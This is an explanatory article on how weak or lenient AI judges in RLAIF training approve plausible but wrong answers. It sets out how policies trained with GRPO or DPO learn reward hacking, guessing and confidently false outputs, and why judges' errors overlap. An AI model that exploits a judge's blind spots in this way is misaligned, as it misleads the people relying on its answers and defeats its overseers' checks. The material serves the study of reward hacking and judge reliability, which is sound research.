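# Weak AI judges and the confident false answers of the language models they train

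## How an AI judge's verdicts train a larger model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Later, its developers give it questions, grade its answers, and adjust the model so that answers with good grades become more likely. People used to do this grading and still do some of it, but now another language model often does it instead. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the model that grades it the judge. The judge often has no answer key, and it may be smaller or older than the policy. If the judge approves wrong answers that look right, the policy can learn to write more of them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better.

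In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the policy had to find the total. It correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 pictures and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counted as acceptance.

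The policy had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) and the judge had 7 billion, so a judge can miss a slip like this even when it isn't the weaker model. The solution's steps come in the right order and only the last addition is wrong, so a reader who does not redo the addition has little reason to object. Wang's paper is a single-author preprint. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and Wang reports that he checked the numbers and read all the answer samples himself.

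### The training loop

In each cycle of training, the developer takes a question from a large pool and has the policy write several answers, which differ because the policy picks each next word partly at random. The judge then evaluates the answers. Wang's judge received the problem and one solution, followed by "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The training software computed a score by comparing how likely the judge was to answer Yes with how likely it was to answer No. Other developers show the judge two answers and ask which is better. In either case, an algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers with good verdicts more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the verdicts, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

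Several algorithms can update the policy, and they need different things from the judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, made such pairs from yes-or-no verdicts by pairing an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected. Each update raises the probability that the policy writes the chosen answer and lowers the probability that it writes the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks contrary to their marks get more weight. DPO measures these changes against a frozen copy of the original policy, which limits how far the new policy drifts from it.

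A learned reward model adds a stage between the judge and the policy. The developer collects many preference pairs and trains a separate network to give every single answer a number, in such a way that chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to probabilities. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

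A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Once the reward model fits the pairs, it replaces the original judge in grading the policy's new answers, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly. The training also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting version. One reason, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

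In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward model learns from the early policy's answers and goes stale as the policy changes. They tried dropping the reward model and asking the judge for a score from 1 to 10 at every step. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This removes the staleness but exposes the policy directly to any errors the judge makes.

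Wang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, which can come from a reward model or a judge. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, as in Wang's runs, and the judge accepts six (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. The update then makes the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If the judge accepts all eight, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts on that question.

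An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes less computation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often runs with far more answers per question than its predecessors, because it rates each answer only by comparison with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

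Comparisons can also provide the rewards for GRPO. In *MENLO* (2025), a project on making answers sound native in 47 languages, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the judge compared them in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average score over its comparisons. The team left one of its quality dimensions out of this training, local factual accuracy, which its judges still had difficulty with.

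### Counting a judge's errors

Wang's judge was reference-free, meaning that it saw the question and the model's answer but no correct answer to compare it with. To measure how often such a judge is wrong, an experimenter needs each answer's gold label, which records whether the answer is actually correct. The experimenter hides this label from the judge and must also keep it out of the training reward if it is to serve as an independent check. Mathematics suits these experiments because software can compare an answer's final number with the reference solution.

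The table below considers 100 answers, half of them correct. It uses the acceptance rates that the judge in the picture-counting case had before reinforcement learning began. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that this judge would pass 80% of the policy's correct answers. At that threshold, it also passed about 22% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
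| Answer is correct | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Answer is wrong | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| All answers | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, here 51%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 11 out of 50, or 22%. The picture-counting solution would be one of those 11.

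Subtracting true accuracy from the approval rate gives the judge-truth gap. In the table it is 51 − 50, a single percentage point, which looks excellent for a judge that has just misjudged 21 answers out of 100. The ten correct answers it turned away almost cancel the eleven wrong ones it let in. Zhou writes the relation out:

gap = (share of wrong answers × false-positive rate) − (share of correct answers × share of those rejected).

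With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 0.22 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.01. A small gap at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell right from wrong, and the false-positive rate is a better measure.

For a given false-positive rate, the share of the judge's approvals that are mistaken depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the questions get harder and only 20 answers in 100 are correct, while the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. The judge now accepts 16 correct answers and about 18 wrong ones, so more than half of its approvals are mistaken.

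### Why developers let a model do the grading

The name RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote about ten principles, whereas RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. A model then read two replies to a provocative request and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices, combined with human verdicts on helpfulness, trained a reward model, which then trained the assistant.

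The following year, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. Human raters preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those of a baseline model, which had only learned to imitate example summaries, 71% of the time. The figure for the policy trained on human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. These results make a strong practical case for AI feedback. But the study measured raters' preferences and, separately, harmlessness, so it leaves open whether AI feedback also rewards claims that are merely plausible.

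AI judges have attractions besides price. Where an automatic checker can mark a final number or run a program's tests, developers can use it as the reward. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list work that has no such checker, such as good writing and open-ended research. Even code has to be maintainable as well as pass its tests. A single attempt at a long task can also, they note, run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and human graders could not keep up with training at that length.

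Released models have also been trained this way. *Olmo 3* (2025) built its DPO data partly from pairs that a GPT model had judged. Other pairs involved no judge, and the chosen answer simply came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model also wrote longer answers, so these pairs reflected a preference for length as well as any difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, reports that many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

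### How the judge comes to be the weaker model

Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision might work for very capable systems if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion to that of the system it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with what its developers intend. The supervisor's ability may not keep pace, for ordinary reasons.

A laboratory training its most capable model has nothing more capable to grade it with, and the best finished model available is the previous one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the research paper that shares its title with the Google DeepMind post, call using the previous model as the judge a natural way for development to proceed. The post's forecast that current models will supply the rewards for their successors comes from people who work on the problem, not from a survey of what laboratories do.

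A smaller judge also saves computation, because the judge has to read every answer the policy writes, sometimes more than once. Kenton and colleagues, for example, sampled eight verdicts on each answer and used the share of favourable ones as the reward. Lee and colleagues chose the smaller of their two labelling models to save computation when they scored answers directly, although it was no smaller than the policy. In one of its set-ups, *RRC* (2026) used a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on human preference data, to score a larger policy with 8 billion.

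A judge can also fall behind the policy during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, while the judge stayed frozen. A weak judge here means one that is less able at the task than the policy is or can become through training. Comparing parameter counts or testing both models only at the start of training is therefore not enough to identify one.

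Developers can update a reward model during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. This keeps the reward model's training data close to what the policy now writes, but the new answers still need verdicts. If those verdicts come from the same frozen judge, the updated reward model learns the judge's mistakes about the new answers.

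## What a judge measures when it cannot check the answer

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes, so the kind of mistake matters. A judge can approve a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error. It can also have that knowledge, or be able to work out the answer, and still defer to the answer it was given. Or it can detect the error but give it too little weight in the verdict. More knowledge would help in the first case but might make little difference in the other two.

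### Ignorance, deference and leniency

The competition-mathematics experiment with the Gemini models is a simple case of missing knowledge. On roughly a third of the problems, the judge had no correct answer of its own to compare with the policy's.

A judge's scores can depend heavily on the facts it is given. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that a dataset labelled wrong but their own annotators found to be right. Judges that saw only the dataset's list of accepted answers gave these 26 an average score between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Without those facts, judges unfairly rejected correct answers, partly because the list was incomplete. A judge that lacks the facts is just as poorly equipped to catch a false claim.

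Deference is harder to detect, because from the outside it looks like ignorance. Zhou separates the two with a short argument. Suppose a judge works out its own answer, uninfluenced by the one on show, and accepts only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the very same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − (share of those problems that the judge solves correctly).

Zhou's judge failed on only about 7% of the problems in question, which puts the ceiling at 7%. Yet with an instruction to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Ignorance can explain at most a tenth of that. Zhou also turns the excess into a lower bound on how much information passes from the displayed answer into the judge's supposedly independent one. The bound is 2 × 0.65², or about 0.84 nats, which equals 1.2 bits, slightly more than the answer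 to one yes-or-no question can carry. This calculation assumes that the judge really did the recomputation. It may simply have skipped it, but then too it had the ability to find the error and did not use it. (Making the judge commit to its own answer first removes nearly all of these approvals.)

A judge can defer to a wrong solution even when it has the answer key. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eight collections of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Every judge saw the reference answer alongside the solution it had to grade. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right verdict on 96% of the solutions to a set of varied grade-school problems when it had to answer immediately, but on only 85.5% when it could reason at length. The errors were concentrated in solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong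 final answer, where the judge retraced the plausible steps and reached the wrong verdict. Judges also abandoned correct verdicts when three copies of another model debated. In 35 to 40% of the cases where the copies initially disagreed, a copy that had the correct verdict gave it up.

There are few clear examples of a judge noticing a flaw and accepting the answer anyway. The closest comes from the same study, where researchers told judges to award partial credit and not to penalize minor errors. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the instruction had changed the question from whether the answer is correct to whether the attempt is reasonable. That fits the numbers, but the judge replied with a single word, so there is no written reasoning to confirm that it noticed the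 errors it accepted. The same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. An instruction to be strict caused a similar loss in Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy fell 11.9 points when its long reasoning led it to reject correct solutions.

### How often wrong answers pass

Zhou measured five judges on the same answers before any training against a judge. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school problems in a terse format that left no room for reasoning, which limited its accuracy to about 21%. No judge saw a reference answer. The table gives the rates for each judge, and for a panel of the first three that accepts an answer only if all three do. The last column follows from the other two and the policy's accuracy.

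| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of approvals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 96% | 65% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 48% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 57% | 69% |
| Panel of three | 75% | 44% | 69% |

If a developer had approved every answer without reading it, 79% of the approvals would have been mistaken. With the best judge in the table, 69% are mistaken. Larger judges in the Qwen family do slightly better, but a judge with more than three times the policy's parameters still accepts more than half of the policy's wrong answers.

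These high rates don't hold everywhere. The judge in the picture-counting case passed only about 22% of wrong answers. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both policy and judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers. The rate depends largely on the threshold, the format of the answers and how easy the policy's mistakes are to spot, so no single percentage describes judges in general.

### Which way the errors lean

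A judge's false-positive rate can be high even when most of its errors are false rejections, if most of the answers are correct. The rate therefore doesn't show which kind of error is more common. In *SLMJury*, Laddha and colleagues report that 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. These judges erred on about 11 answers in 100, with six or seven false acceptances and about four false rejections. If, say, 80 of the 100 answers were correct, the judges would be rejecting 5% of the correct answers and accepting about a third of the wrong ones, a much larger difference than the one between the error counts.

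There is some reason to distrust this figure, though. The grading software marked a solution as wrong whenever it failed to find a final answer in it, so a judge that rightly accepted such a solution was recorded as making a false acceptance. There is a hint of this kind of error in the scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Six judges of quite different sizes, given the answer key and allowed to reason first, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%. The judges might each have misread a fifth of the cases, but faulty labels would produce the same pattern. The paper allows for only a small fraction of mislabelled answers, in mathematical notation and number formats.

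*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a second case of leniency, with a recent judge. GPT-5.4 and human raters used a scale of 0 to 2 to score a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44, while the people gave 1.24. For support in the retrieved text, which the judge was given, the averages were almost the same, at 1.67 and 1.63. Agreement on individual answers was weaker than those averages suggest. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge and the raters reached 0.40 for support in the text and only 0.14 for correctness.

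Other judges lean towards rejection. Feng and colleagues tested three kinds of judge on fresh factual answers, giving each judge a list of accepted answers. On average, correct answers lost 0.16 to 0.20 points out of 1, while wrong answers gained 0.03 to 0.07. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions when it compared an automatic grader with human raters. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which amounts to 15% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

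A list of accepted answers probably accounts for part of this strictness, because a judge may reject a correct answer that is worded differently or missing from the list. But a reference cannot be the whole explanation, because the *SLMJury* judges had one too and still leaned towards acceptance, at least by the labels the study used. Instructions and thresholds also shift the balance, as the experiments with lenient and strict prompts show. The direction of a judge's errors therefore has to be measured on the task in question. In Zhou's figures, judges grading without any reference clearly lean towards acceptance, though the figures cover only a handful of small models and one kind of problem.

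### Stronger policies and unfamiliar answers

Early tests of AI judges mostly measured their agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another (cited in Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). Agreement is a fair standard for taste, but people sometimes prefer wrong answers, and a judge that copies their preferences will prefer those answers too.

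In a stricter test, the judge sees two answers, one objectively right and one objectively wrong, and has to pick the better one. Guessing gets half of these pairs right. JudgeBench contains such pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and Laddha and colleagues report that even GPT-4o scored close to the guessing rate on its hard pairs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. But it shows that a judge can match people's preferences well and still be almost unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one on difficult questions.

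Researchers can also use pairs like these to study what happens when the policy improves and the judge does not. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from nine models. Four older or smaller models got 17 to 26% of their attempts right, and five stronger ones got 42 to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model. The researchers then trained three judge models with each of three methods, using only pairs from the weaker group, and tested the resulting nine judges on both groups.

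All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Neither a larger judge nor a particular training method reliably prevented the drop. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead improved their performance on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

A judge's accuracy seems to depend on its familiarity with the kind of answer it is judging, as well as on the difficulty of the problem. The stronger models' pairs may be harder, since a strong model gets the easy problems right every time and so produces both right and wrong answers mainly on difficult ones. But difficulty alone would not explain why judges trained on strong answers did better on the strong pairs than on the weak ones in eight of nine cases. Most of the judges also lost accuracy on problems absent from their training, by as much as 10 points, so familiarity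 with the questions matters too.

Singh and colleagues found that even a further round of training on newer answers recovered a good part of the judges' lost performance. But they could label every new answer from known solutions, which developers who rely on a judge often lack. The study also covers only judges trained for the task, and a general model that is simply prompted to judge may respond differently to newer answers.

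A judge's overall accuracy can rise without the judge getting better at catching errors, because a stronger model makes fewer of them. In *SLMJury*, judges tended to be more accurate on the solutions of the stronger of two student models, and the weakest judge gained most, by 5 to 8 points. Laddha and colleagues explain that correct solutions are easier to verify than incorrect ones, and a stronger model writes more of them. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 88% of the time when the model it judges is right 80% of the time, and 93% of the time when the model is right 95% of the time. In both cases the judge still accepts 40% of the wrong answers, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

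As the policy learns to solve the problems that a weak judge can also solve, its remaining errors are likely to be on problems the judge cannot reliably solve. The independence argument then offers less protection, because its ceiling on false acceptances is the judge's own failure rate. A judge that solves 93% of the relevant problems could in principle hold false acceptances to 7%, but for one that solves 40% the ceiling is 60%. This problem adds to any tendency the judge has to defer.

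### Different judges, the same errors

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a developer could ask several of them and trust only the answers they all accept. The three judges on Zhou's panel come from different companies' model families and accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer about 24% of the time (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76). The panel accepted 44%. Nobody had yet trained the policy to fool any of these judges, so such training did not cause the overlap.

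In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch looked for the same overlap among current commercial judges. They gave three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 5,000 grading decisions on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. They also ran Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over a fixed list of verdicts and writes no explanation. From each of the seven sets of texts with graded scales, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors, 84 in all, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same texts. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

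Some repetition would occur anyway, because judges may share habits such as never giving top marks. The researchers therefore estimated how often each model gave the same wrong verdict on other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. The estimate was 50.3%, so shared habits would explain about half of the repetition but not the rest. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. When the researchers started instead from the errors of a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the three inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of them, compared with an expected 47.9%.

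An "error" in this study means a departure from human ratings, and those ratings are unreliable. Of the 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models also gave lower marks on average than the people did. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case the judges' shared errors reflect a common reading of the criteria more than a common failure to notice faults. Zhou's overlap is smaller, but the wrong answers there are arithmetically wrong, so it is more direct evidence that judges fail to recognize the same false answers.

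Pooling verdicts improved accuracy little in either of the studies that tried it with current or recent judges. Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which a typical panel was reliably more accurate than its best member. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes, though faulty labels would have the same effect, since every judge would be marked wrong on the same items. Earlier work that Rao and Callison-Burch cite covered more than 350 language models and found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, even those from different companies. Using better judges may therefore not make a panel's mistakes more independent.

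### Plausibility and truth

Zhou concludes that a judge without a reference "scores plausibility, not correctness", but taken literally, that claim goes further than the measurements support. All five judges in the table accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 21 to 38 percentage points, so their verdicts carry information about truth. However, a judge that responded only to plausibility would also show such a difference, because wrong answers often look wrong. The difference therefore can't settle whether the judges respond to anything besides plausibility.

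AI judges can usually compare an answer with a standard when they have one. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of answers to questions with a single correct answer and on 99.3% where there were several. Most of the larger judges in *SLMJury* reached 97 to 99% on grade-school mathematics when they had the reference solution, but did less well on commonsense questions. GPT-5.4 came close to the human average when judging whether a text it was given supported the answer. The factual judges in Feng and colleagues' study gave correct answers much better marks once they had the relevant facts. Without a standard, judges seem to rely partly on the answer under review to decide what is correct.

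That supports a weaker version of Zhou's claim. He assumes that all judges respond to a hidden signal, plausibility, which would explain why they accept the same wrong answers. Shared training data or a shared weakness in arithmetic would also produce the overlap. The recomputation result is better evidence, because the judge could solve almost all of the problems and still accepted the displayed answer. But the Llama judge's 13% false-positive rate on its own answers shows that some judges catch most errors without a reference.

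In Zhou's test, Qwen3-4B's rejections were also more reliable than its approvals. When it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong about 97% of the time, because it hardly ever rejected a correct one. Its approval raised the chance that an answer was right only from 21% to 28%.

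## How mistaken approvals become a training signal

The training software receives only the judge's verdicts. When Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge approves an answer, the software treats it as good, although 72% of those approvals are mistaken. What the policy learns from these approvals depends on which answers the algorithm compares and on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern the policy can learn.

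### How far approval can exceed accuracy

If the policy's accuracy is e, and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are t and f, the judge approves a fraction e·t + (1 − e)·f of the answers. The judge-truth gap, which is the approval rate minus the accuracy, is then (1 − e)·f − e·(1 − t).

Before training, 20.9% of the answers from Zhou's policy were correct. The judge approved 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Approved correct answers therefore made up 20.1% of all answers and approved wrong answers 51.5%, for a total approval rate of 71.6%. Approval already exceeded accuracy by 50.7 percentage points.

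The gap between approval and accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything, and then it equals 1 − e, or 0.791 here. No experiment could break this ceiling, because it only restates that approval cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can show how close training brings the gap to the ceiling, and in Zhou's main runs it came close. The ceiling explains why accurate policies have less room to go wrong. If a policy is right 90% of the time, approval can exceed accuracy by at most 10 points. The ceiling rises if training makes the policy less accurate.

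The formula also shows how little this reward ultimately favours accuracy. A policy that answered every question correctly would get 96.4% approval, since the judge rejects 3.6% of correct answers. A policy that stayed at 20.9% accuracy but wrote only the kinds of wrong answer that this judge accepts would get 99.2%. Both figures assume that t keeps its starting value. Training moves in small steps, so the policy may still become more accurate along the way if that is the easier route to approval, but the reward does not favour correct answers over wrong ones that the judge accepts.

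### What the preference pairs teach

Zhou formed his preference pairs from four answers to each training question. The table gives a rough estimate of how often each combination of correct and wrong answers occurs in those pairs, calculated from his rates rather than counted from his training data. The estimate assumes that each pair combines a random accepted answer with an independently drawn rejected one. Of the accepted answers, 28% are correct (0.201 out of 0.716), and of the rejected answers, 97% are wrong. Multiplying these shares and their complements gives the figures in the table.

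| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| Correct | Wrong | 27% |
| Wrong | Correct | 2% |
| Correct | Correct | under 1% |

When a pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, the correct answer is chosen about 14 times out of 15. Those pairs mostly teach the policy to prefer correct answers, but they make up only 29% of the total. Most of the pairs teach it to prefer one wrong answer to another, and gold labels would produce no such pairs.

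The effect of these wrong-against-wrong pairs depends on why the judge accepted one error and rejected the other. If it chose at random, their effects would largely cancel out. But if it tended to accept complete solutions with a mistake in the final calculation, the pairs would consistently train the model towards such solutions.

The same judge produces a better training signal when the policy is more accurate. If the policy were 80% accurate and t and f were unchanged, 61% of the pairs would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and only 10% would compare two wrong answers.

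The independence assumption does not account for both answers in a pair responding to the same question. Some questions are easy for the policy and others are too hard, so its answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where the policy always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, no pair would contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, and about 96% would contrast two wrong answers. The true share of such pairs probably lies between 70% and 96%. Some questions also produce no pair because the judge accepts all four answers, which would happen on about a quarter of the questions if the verdicts were independent.

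A judge's mistakes can also cluster by question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model had written to mathematics problems. Grading errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin's graders were simple programs that compared the final answer with a key, not AI judges, and she cautions that the figure may partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Still, clustering means a developer cannot count on several verdicts on one question to average out a mistake.

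### Groups without a correct answer

In GRPO, the contrast between a gold label and a judge is sharpest when the policy fails completely. Suppose all eight of its answers to a question are wrong. A gold label gives each of them a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the reward on this question. (As Xin notes, a penalty for moving away from the starting model can still change the policy. Wang's runs had no such penalty.)

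A judge that gives graded scores, as Wang's did, almost always scores some answers higher than others. If seven wrong answers score 0.10 and an eighth scores 0.14, the judge has rated all eight as probably wrong, but GRPO subtracts the average of 0.105 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.013. The slightly more plausible answer gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Scores of 1 and 0 would have given the same numbers, because the division removes the scale. The policy therefore gets a strong push towards an answer that the judge rated as unlikely to be right. An "I don't know" would probably have done no better than the seven, so the training rewards guessing.

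Yes-or-no verdicts have the same effect whenever the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects others. This would happen in about 97% of groups that contain only wrong answers if the judge had Zhou's false-positive rate of 0.651 and its verdicts were independent.

Groups in which every answer is wrong can be common. With the most flexible of Xin's grading programs, 26% of all answers passed, and in 65% of the groups all eight answers got the same verdict. All eight can have passed in at most 26% of the groups, so the program marked every answer wrong in at least 38%. The answers came from a small model, and some of the problems were difficult. A stronger model would fail completely less often, but developers often want to train on questions that the policy cannot yet answer. On those questions, a gold reward frequently gives every answer in a group the same score, while a judge's reward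 ranks some wrong answers above others.

### Accuracy that falls and accuracy that never rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the classic curve for training against an imperfect reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained a policy against each of the smaller models. The policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose at first and later fell.

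Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, they fitted the true score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d × (α − β log d).

The constant α mainly sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. By this formula, the true score returns to its starting value once the policy has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score began to fall later. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and its measured score exceeded its true score by about as much. This is some evidence that a bigger policy doesn't automatically exploit a fixed reward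 model more, though it comes from only two policy sizes.

Random noise in the reward would not by itself make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues show this for a measured reward that equals the true one plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting answers with a high measured reward then partly selects lucky noise. But each extra point of measured reward still brings, on average,

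variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. The gain is disappointing but never negative. The researchers therefore put the fall down mainly to the reward model's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the reward model may go on favouring length well past the point where it helps.

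The same rise and fall appears with methods that skip the reward model, such as the DPO that Zhou used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fits the results of these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so this is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

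In Zhou's and Wang's runs, by contrast, the judge's approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly flat. In some of Wang's runs accuracy fell, without clearly improving first. Wang says he is not measuring overoptimisation in Gao's sense. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the term as a regime in which higher measured reward strictly means lower true reward, and flat accuracy does not meet that definition.

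The difference probably comes from where the errors lie. Gao's smaller reward models had learned from true labels on the policy's own answers, so they were useful near the policy's starting point and could do damage only after the policy moved away from it. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training began, so it could do damage from the start.

If accuracy rises and then falls during training, the best place to stop is at the peak, but if it never rises, stopping early only limits the harm. A flat curve doesn't prove that the judge caused the problem, since the policy might not have improved with that training recipe under any reward. Checking this requires a run with the same recipe and gold labels.

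### Can a strong model ignore its supervisor's mistakes?

Evidence suggests that a capable model need not inherit the errors in its training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels the student had closed. If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

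On 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Larger students also copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the student has already learned a lot about the task from earlier training, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform, even if many of them are wrong.

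The results were much poorer on the task closest to chatbot training, predicting which reply people would prefer, where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This weakens the case that a weak judge might be good enough for a strong policy. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then dropped within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also concludes that the weak model limits what the student can achieve and warns against training too long on its labels.

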